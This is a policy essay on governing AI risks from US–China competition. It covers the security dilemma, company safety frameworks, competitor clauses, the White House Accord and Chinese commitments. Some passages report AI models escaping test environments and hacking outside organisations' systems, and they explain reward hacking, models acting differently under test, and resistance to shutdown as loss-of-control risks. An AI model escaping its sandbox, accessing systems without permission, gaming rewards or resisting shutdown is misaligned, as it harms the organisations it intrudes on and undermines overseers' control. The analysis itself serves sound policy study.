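# Governing AI risks from competition between states: rules for firms and agreements between governments

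## The AI race between states and the two ways of governing it

At a summit that ended on 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and to open a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later, six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising to police themselves, according to Basu in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

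International AI governance means making rules for AI that apply across borders. Part of it deals with dangers that arise because states compete with one another, and there are two broad ways to address these. One is to put duties on the companies that build AI systems. The other is for governments to agree, by treaty or less formally, on what each of them will do. People who work on the subject disagree about which of the two an international system should be based on, partly because they use the same words for different things.

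### The two leading countries and the gap between them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Two countries build nearly all of it. In the United States, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI compete with them, and Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry depends on. These are the six companies that signed the September accord.

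China has more competing AI firms than America. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. DeepSeek is the best known abroad, because its sudden success in early 2025 wiped a trillion dollars off American technology shares. Another is Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. An accord signed by half a dozen firms covers almost the whole American frontier, but a similar accord in China would need many more signatures, and probably new ones every year.

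Published estimates of the gap between the best US and Chinese models differ widely. China Daily, a state newspaper, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (9 October 2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the prospect of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). The nine months are a warning about what may happen, so they do not contradict a small gap in October. The units also differ, since the percentage compares two scores on the same day, while the lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current score. If scores climb slowly, a small difference can take a long time to close.

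In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's lag may be the wrong number for anyone considering restraint. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic computing power, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models to speed up the work. If the American part is large, a slower American frontier would slow the Chinese one too, but if it is small, Chinese firms could use the time to catch up. The split therefore affects how much of their lead American companies would lose through unilateral restraint, in which one competitor slows down or takes more care while its rivals remain free not to.

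### Whom a rule binds, and how strongly

Whether an arrangement binds a firm or a state is a separate question from whether it binds by a promise or by law, though the two are easy to confuse.

A firm-focused framework is a set of duties for AI companies, which they may adopt voluntarily or domestic law may impose. Voluntary adoption has been much more common so far. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It found that most efforts to manage the risks remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

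An interstate agreement is an undertaking between governments, either about their own conduct or about the conduct they will require of firms. If it binds them in international law it is a formal agreement, in other words a treaty. If it does not, it is an informal agreement, and joint statements, declarations and communication channels all belong here. With the two questions kept apart, there are four possibilities:

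| | By voluntary promise | By law |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms** | The White House Accord of September 2026 | The European Union's AI Act |
| **States** | The US–China dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 | The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons |

The White House Accord is grouped with the rules for firms, although a government hosted it, because the companies made the promises. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The AI Act is also in that group, although a union of states made it, because its duties on AI developers fall on companies. The treaty is a nuclear one because the United States and China have no treaty with each other on frontier AI.

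"By law" also means less in the bottom row than in the top one. A regulator can fine a company, and a court can make it pay. No authority has that power over the United States and China, so a treaty between them would last as long as each thought it worth keeping or expected the other to respond to a breach. A treaty still creates a legal obligation, which a joint statement does not, and it may be harder to drop when an administration changes.

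The two approaches can also be combined. Two governments might agree by treaty to require a licence for the largest AI systems, and each would then pass a law that binds its own companies. Either step could fail on its own, since a state might never pass the law, or it might pass a good law that its companies ignore.

Political scientists define an international regime as the principles, rules and procedures on which states' expectations converge in one field, so a regime is wider than any single document. The nuclear regime includes the non-proliferation treaty, but also the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, export controls and many habitual practices. An AI regime could likewise draw on all four cells of the table, but people disagree about which it should rely on most.

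### A test for risks between states

Only some AI risks have much to do with relations between governments. One way to identify these is to ask whether a risk would remain even if every AI company perfectly followed its own safety rules and those its government has imposed.

Competition between states may be the reason a risk would remain even if every firm followed the rules. But some risks would remain even under perfect compliance in a world with only one government. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A company might run every required test and still release a dangerous model because of this gap in the science of testing. A risk from competition between states is therefore one that would remain under perfect compliance and that rivalry between governments creates or sustains.

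The test has to use the actual rules, because anyone can get the answer "no" by imagining a rule that forbids companies from doing anything a rival government might find alarming. No company has adopted such a rule, and no government competing with another is likely to impose one.

### The security dilemma

States can end up in a race that none of them wanted. Suppose the US government pays for an enormous data centre because it is afraid of falling behind. Chinese officials cannot rule out a bid for supremacy, so they build one too, which seems to confirm the American fear. Each response is reasonable, but both countries end up having spent a great deal and feeling less safe than when they started. This is called a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another feel less safe and respond in kind.

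*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that several features of AI make the dilemma worse. Analysts cannot count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and their estimates of what a given system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Each government therefore has to guess how capable its rival's AI is, and a cautious one will guess high.

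The race also depends on how large a prize governments imagine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable than that. (The Trump administration has lately begun to use "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, which is why the phrase appears in the American account of the September summit. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's notice of the same agreement, uses only "AI".) Some researchers expect that AI able to improve AI would produce an "intelligence explosion", a cycle of faster and faster advances. If they are right, a small lead could quickly become a huge one, and some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate all the others. A government that believes this will see a lag of a few months as more than an ordinary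 commercial setback. The security dilemma depends on what governments believe, so this belief matters even if it is wrong.

A small gap may also be especially dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and the advantage of being first. In the model, competition was particularly dangerous when competitors were closely matched. Investment in safety could even increase the total risk, because it encouraged competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The model does not represent Washington and Beijing specifically, but they are fairly closely matched if the 3 percent gap that China Daily reported is right.

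A common rule that binds every competitor at once is the standard solution to a security dilemma, because nobody who accepts it has to fear that the others are pulling ahead. But it reassures competitors only if they can verify that the others are complying, which is difficult with AI because the technology is hard to count.

Some steps make both sides safer even without a rule. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping such systems under control. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But Ding's research, which Hatz summarises, found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust,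 because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival could overtake the state that started the race, the race could lead to war, and humanity could lose control of the technology.

At most one country can win a race to AGI, and it may not be the one that started ahead. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. If China was not already trying to build AGI, such a programme would give it a strong reason to start, and Washington would then face a more determined competitor than the one it had feared. Some analysts also think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

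The article gives this danger the least space, and on its own it is the weakest argument against racing. A supporter of the race can answer that a country that does not race may also fall behind, and is more likely to. The argument works only if the rival would otherwise have gone slowly, and people dispute whether China would.

War could start in several ways. Military AI shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, which creates pressure to hand parts of the decision to machines. Nobody can measure the balance of AI power well, so two governments in a confrontation might each expect to win. One of them might also not know that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

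Governments may also fear a shift in power that has not happened yet. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. He may well be right about the engineering, but a government that mistakenly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent could still be quick to fire in a crisis.

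Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme to stop it from succeeding, and their reasons seem good. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not work, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it saw clear signs that its rival's AI was in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a possible cause of war.

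Loss of control is the danger without a close precedent in earlier arms races. It starts from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to collect the reward. A model may also behave well in training for reasons its developers cannot see, and behave differently elsewhere. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do terrible harm without being hostile. It might use up resources that people need, and it would have a reason to resist being shut down, since almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running.

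Researchers still disagree about how likely this is. In a survey of AI researchers in 2023, forty percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

In a race, a competitor that believes everything depends on being first has a reason to neglect safety, because AI is faster and easier to build without much attention to it. Alignment research gets less time, money and staff. Secrecy grows, which makes public criticism harder, and the two countries best placed to do safety research together can no longer do so. If several developers each decide whether a system is safe enough, the least cautious one decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

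Even sane officials may tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they see defeat by a rival state as the worst possible outcome. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this reasoning with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If governments on both sides reason this way, each adds to the risk the other is taking.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the same danger. He argued that the United States should race, because a country with a healthy lead can give up part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and can then press others into a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that a lot must go right for this plan to work. China must not attack first, the United States must then be able to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power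 without unacceptable losses, and it must want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that desire in the Trump administration, and add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States.

The size of the lead also limits how long the United States can slow down without falling behind, unless Chinese developers depend so heavily on American models that they would slow down too. Even the nine months Ahmed warned of would be a short time to solve a research problem that has been open for many years.

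### Clear cases and mixed ones

Automating nuclear decisions clearly passes the test for a risk between states. A government that fears a surprise attack might give a computer system authority to launch its missiles if its leaders are dead or out of contact. Even if every company involved followed its safety rules and the system did what the buyer asked for, the danger would remain, because the government chose this arrangement out of fear of another government. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Several states have since given assurances about human control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind.

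Good work by firms would still help in limited ways. For example, it could make the system harder for an enemy to manipulate or less likely to repeat the biases in its training data. But it could not give leaders more time in a crisis, which depends on agreements between governments. At the September summit, China and the United States also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

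An ordinary product accident doesn't involve competition between states, so domestic law can address it. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that deletes a customer's records because the company skipped a check that its own rules required. The company may have skipped the check to beat a domestic competitor, and such competition can be fierce and do real damage. But one legislature has authority over both firms and can make the check compulsory for both.

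Suppose a company plans six weeks of tests before it releases a model. Its government fears that a foreign rival is about to pull ahead, and the company releases the model after two weeks. If the six weeks were a firm commitment, perfect compliance would have prevented the harm, so the test points to the firm, even though the pressure came from abroad. If the government removed the requirement first, the company complied perfectly with a weaker rule and the risk remains. The same is true if the company's own framework contained a competitor clause, which lets a firm relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable system with weaker ones. In both of these last two cases, rivalry between states can weaken the rules themselves, and stricter compliance would not help.

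This mixed case is probably the most important in practice. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors, and the administration has declared that it is determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. A government that thinks this way can't be relied on to write strict rules for its own firms.

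### Whether China is racing

The two countries clearly compete in AI. It is less clear whether both are racing to superintelligence, and much of the argument above depends on that.

The American side of the race is easy to document, at least in words. The commission called for a new Manhattan Project, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Berkowitz, the president has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

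There is much less evidence that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that, at least in public, China does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, and that neither country shows the secrecy and control of technology that went with the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations tied to the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Some of them probably believe it, but others have a commercial interest, since much of the lobbying comes from technology companies and a foreign threat is a useful argument against regulation. American conduct does not entirely fit a race for world domination either. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to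 China under certain conditions.

This argument relies heavily on what is visible in public, and a government would not announce a secret programme. The Manhattan Project was itself secret. The paper also cites some contrary evidence, though only in a footnote, from an October 2025 NBC News report that China was beginning to talk about superintelligence. On the other hand, Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models, which a state would have good reason to stop if it expected those models to lead shortly to a decisive weapon. A narrow gap between Chinese and American capabilities would not show whether China is trying to be first, because a country might also stay close behind the leader if it found it cheaper to follow and learn from American models, as tilmanr and Schaeffer suggest Chinese developers do to a significant extent.

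Part of the disagreement is over the term "arms race". Hatz found general agreement among scholars that it does not fit AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy rather than a type of weapon. Many prefer "technology race", but they accept that a race in military applications can take place within the wider one. Countries may also compete for prestige, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in space. China could therefore be competing hard for markets, military uses and prestige without aiming at superintelligence, and an American official who saw only the spending could easily mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

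Current evidence does not show whether China is racing to superintelligence. If it is not, but Washington acts as if it were, the security dilemma may produce the race that American officials feared, because Beijing could decide that it has no choice but to join. But if China is racing, American restraint based on the opposite assumption would give it time to catch up.

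## What firm-focused frameworks require and how firms have kept them

Most of the rules that now apply to frontier AI companies began as documents the companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. Each company can rewrite its framework, and some have done so with their competitors in mind.

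### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July 2026, is a current example.

The company first identifies dangerous capabilities by thinking through how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's list includes help with making chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with a lot of access and autonomy, and automated research in fields where sudden progress could threaten international security. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

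The company then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it needs stronger precautions. For known chemical and biological weapons, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The threshold is higher for new kinds of weapon, where the model would have to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

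The threshold for automated AI research is closer to a measurement. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and automation is a plausible reason for much of the change. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to making a system nine times larger, a year at double speed is equivalent to making it 81 times larger. Anthropic can count a doubling that it observes or one that it expects. In an amended filing for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models.

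Next the company tests the model. Testers have to draw out everything it can do, because a half-hearted test makes it look safer than it is. METR found a commitment to do this in only seven of the 12 frameworks. Even careful tests can be inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's current policy calls for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, without specifying in detail which tests would settle the question. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

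If a model crosses a threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some prevent misuse by customers. Anthropic uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen for dangerous requests and answers about biological and chemical weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

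Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, and aims to have independent experts review them. But those experts can't veto a release, so the company still makes the decision, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

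A framework matters most when the safeguards are not good enough and the company has to stop developing or releasing a model. Nine of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. All 12 included provisions for changing the framework later.

### Promises that companies have made together

Companies have also made promises as a group. In July 2023 seven American companies agreed with the Biden White House on eight voluntary commitments, and the number of signatories later grew to 16. These included commitments to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what the models could do. The commitments did not define a level of risk at which a company would stop.

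The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further than the promise made to the White House. Sixteen companies from several countries signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below them. But each company still chooses its own thresholds. By December 2025 METR had counted 12 published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none on its list.

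Under Donald Trump, the US government has continued to rely on voluntary measures. In June 2026, he signed an order under which companies may give national security agencies up to 30 days of early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. The order gives the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

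The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the earlier promises, were not among its six signatories. Mascellino reports that before the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

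The accord has four layers of control. At first it set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force, as described by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. (The December list includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which it had bought earlier in the year.)

| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
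|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
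| Board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These layers would be useful, and an outside auditor may notice things that employees miss or prefer not to mention. But the accord has no penalties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Stan adds that the auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor in December and wait a long time for the findings.

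The accord also sets no limit on speed. All four layers are about whether a company's controls work, so a company with excellent controls could still build more capable models as fast as it liked. The accord does not define a danger level at which a company has to stop, although the Seoul signatories promised to define one. In this respect, it is weaker than the promise most of the same companies made two years earlier.

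Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into, although the accord depends on outside auditors. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

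### What Chinese developers have promised

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the closest Chinese equivalent of a Western safety framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers many of the same dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It has two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, after which developers should add safeguards and limit who can use the model. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, at which point they should suspend development or deployment.

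On paper, this is very similar to what Anthropic or OpenAI does, and the explicit early warning is a good idea. But the laboratory doesn't make the leading Chinese commercial models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), lists it among 13 organisations that had a published framework in October 2025. The other 12 are the companies in METR's comparison, and none of them is Chinese. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are missing from both lists, as are Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments.

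In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and invest in safety research. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out in 2025 that these commitments overlap considerably with those Western companies made in Seoul.

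The overlap is mostly in procedure, such as having a team and running tests. The Chinese commitments don't require each company to set a threshold and stop if it can't stay below it, so they are closer to the White House promises of 2023 and the 2026 accord than to the most demanding part of the Seoul text. Comparing voluntary promises also misses much of how Beijing controls its companies. Chinese law requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, which no American federal law does. But that system developed mainly to control what chatbots tell the public, so passing the assessment doesn't show that anyone has carefully checked whether a Chinese model could help someone develop biological weapons.

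### From voluntary practice to law

California, New York and the European Union have written parts of these frameworks into law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, including how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The EU's AI Act, which excludes military uses, puts binding duties on developers, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not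 yet reached. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code (OpenAI 2026).

These laws give a company more reason to follow its own framework but leave much of the content to the company. Under the Californian law, a developer chooses its own thresholds and can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company with a modest framework can therefore obey the law more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

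### How well companies have kept their promises

The most direct study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 signatories on what each had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

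The researchers could only score what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero here may still protect its weights. It may also have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The scores do show that the public can't tell whether most companies kept this promise. Breaking a security promise could also matter more between states than breaking any other, because a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights gets the model without having to train it.

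In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can be disastrous. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Even a company that adopted the best practice from every other framework would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies had not quantified how much risk they would tolerate or clearly specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

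OpenAI's 83 percent does not conflict with SaferAI's low scores. The 83 percent measures how much of what it promised OpenAI has done, while SaferAI rates the quality of written policies, not whether companies follow them. A company that promised fairly little can keep most of its promises and still score low. SaferAI's standard is also debatable, because AI companies lack the decades of experience that older industries such as nuclear power can use to estimate the chance of an accident. SaferAI's scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

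Companies sometimes report their own failures. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area were not designed to confirm the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous, which seems plausible, and it deserves some credit for publishing the failures. But part of its response was to lengthen the required interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. The change may be sensible, but it also shows how easily a company can return to compliance when it writes its own rules.

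More serious failures may not appear in public documents. In September 2026 the New York Times reported, citing internal company emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security. Months later the company's models hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball writes that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident in a California court. A study that scored OpenAI on its public disclosures could not have found this problem, but an external auditor with access to staff and emails might have. This is probably the best argument for the third layer of the White House Accord.

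### Competitor clauses

A company can also lower its safeguards without breaking its framework if the framework has a clause allowing this in response to a competitor. OpenAI added one in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

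Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to competitors' models. The references vary a lot. Amazon asks only whether its model offers more help than existing tools and public research, which might include other models. Meta puts the comparison in the threshold itself, so a model counts as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Taken literally, this means two equally dangerous models from different companies could each fall below the threshold because the other exists.

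The case for competitor clauses is reasonable. Safeguards cost money, take time and make a model less useful to some honest customers. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a company's strict safeguards may not prevent any attacks. The company could also lose customers to less careful rivals and have less influence over how the technology develops.

This defence relies on the claim that lower safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues argue that a company would find this very hard to establish. It would have to know that the rival's model was as capable, when companies struggle to assess even their own models. It would also have to know that the rival's safeguards were weaker, although companies keep some of them secret and an outsider can't see all of them by using the model. A company under commercial pressure is also likely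 to err in its own favour.

Even with perfect information, total risk could rise. For misuse, the argument assumes that bad actors know about the rival's unsafe model and can easily switch to it. Some will not know about it, or will find it too difficult to run, and will use the famous product they already have. An attacker may also find two models with different strengths more useful together than either alone. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault reaches and harms more people.

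The argument fails most clearly for loss of control, because a company that releases an unsafe model adds to the risk even if a competitor has already released one. Suppose one unsafe model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control. If a second company releases an equally unsafe model and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. The models might also interact and make each other more dangerous.

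Williams and colleagues also write that if many companies have such clauses, one company that abandons its safeguards might trigger the clauses of several others at once, so the least responsible developer would set the standard for the whole industry. Standards could also fall slowly, as each company makes a small change that looks acceptable on its own. They point out that an aviation company could hardly cite a competitor's higher death toll to persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures.

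OpenAI's conditions answer part of this criticism. If every company had to stay stricter than the one that triggered its clause, they could not all sink to the lowest level, although each might be only slightly stricter. Having to announce a change would also give regulators and journalists a chance to object. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its conditions. The GovAI brief explains persuasively how these clauses could raise total risk, but it does not document a case in which one has.

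### How the leading companies now treat their rivals' conduct

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it set a much lower bar, saying it might reduce its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

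In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this clause with a structure that remains in the current version. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of what the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the second list if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

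Anthropic describes its previous policy as a promise to keep its own risk acceptable whether or not others did the same. This makes the old policy sound firmer than it was, since it had included the competitor clause for more than a year. The new version still gives up a good deal. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to protect their weights even from well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states. Its own plan for the same threshold includes ambitious security research projects, better records of its internal work and outside review of its risk reports. These are worthwhile, but they don't guarantee the level of protection it recommends. The difference already matters because Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold.

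The current policy also commits Anthropic to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Good behaviour by competitors can therefore raise Anthropic's standards, whereas the old clause allowed bad behaviour to lower them. The new commitments could help companies that would all prefer to be careful but are afraid to go first. They work only if companies can check on one another, and the difficulty of doing so also makes competitor clauses hard to apply.

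Opinions of the rewrite differ. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. Both may be right. The new policy probably describes more accurately what Anthropic would do under pressure, but this also means that the earlier promises were less reliable than they had appeared.

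OpenAI confirmed in May 2026, when it published its document on legal compliance, that its 2025 framework remains the basis for its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them, but it removed that line in September. The September version still allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker protection.

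Google DeepMind also stated in September 2025 that its security recommendations would work only if "the entire frontier AI field" applied them. OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, wherever it is, so a Chinese company that released a powerful model without comparable safeguards could give OpenAI a reason to lower its own. Neither the White House Accord nor a Californian law could stop the Chinese company's release. Anthropic also sees limits to what one company can do, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough. If national regulators take on this job, it thinks countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

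## Whether competing firms can restrain themselves

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 explain why leading companies might need outside help to slow down even if they all want to, but the models differ on whether companies could manage it alone.

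### Why racing firms go faster than they would like

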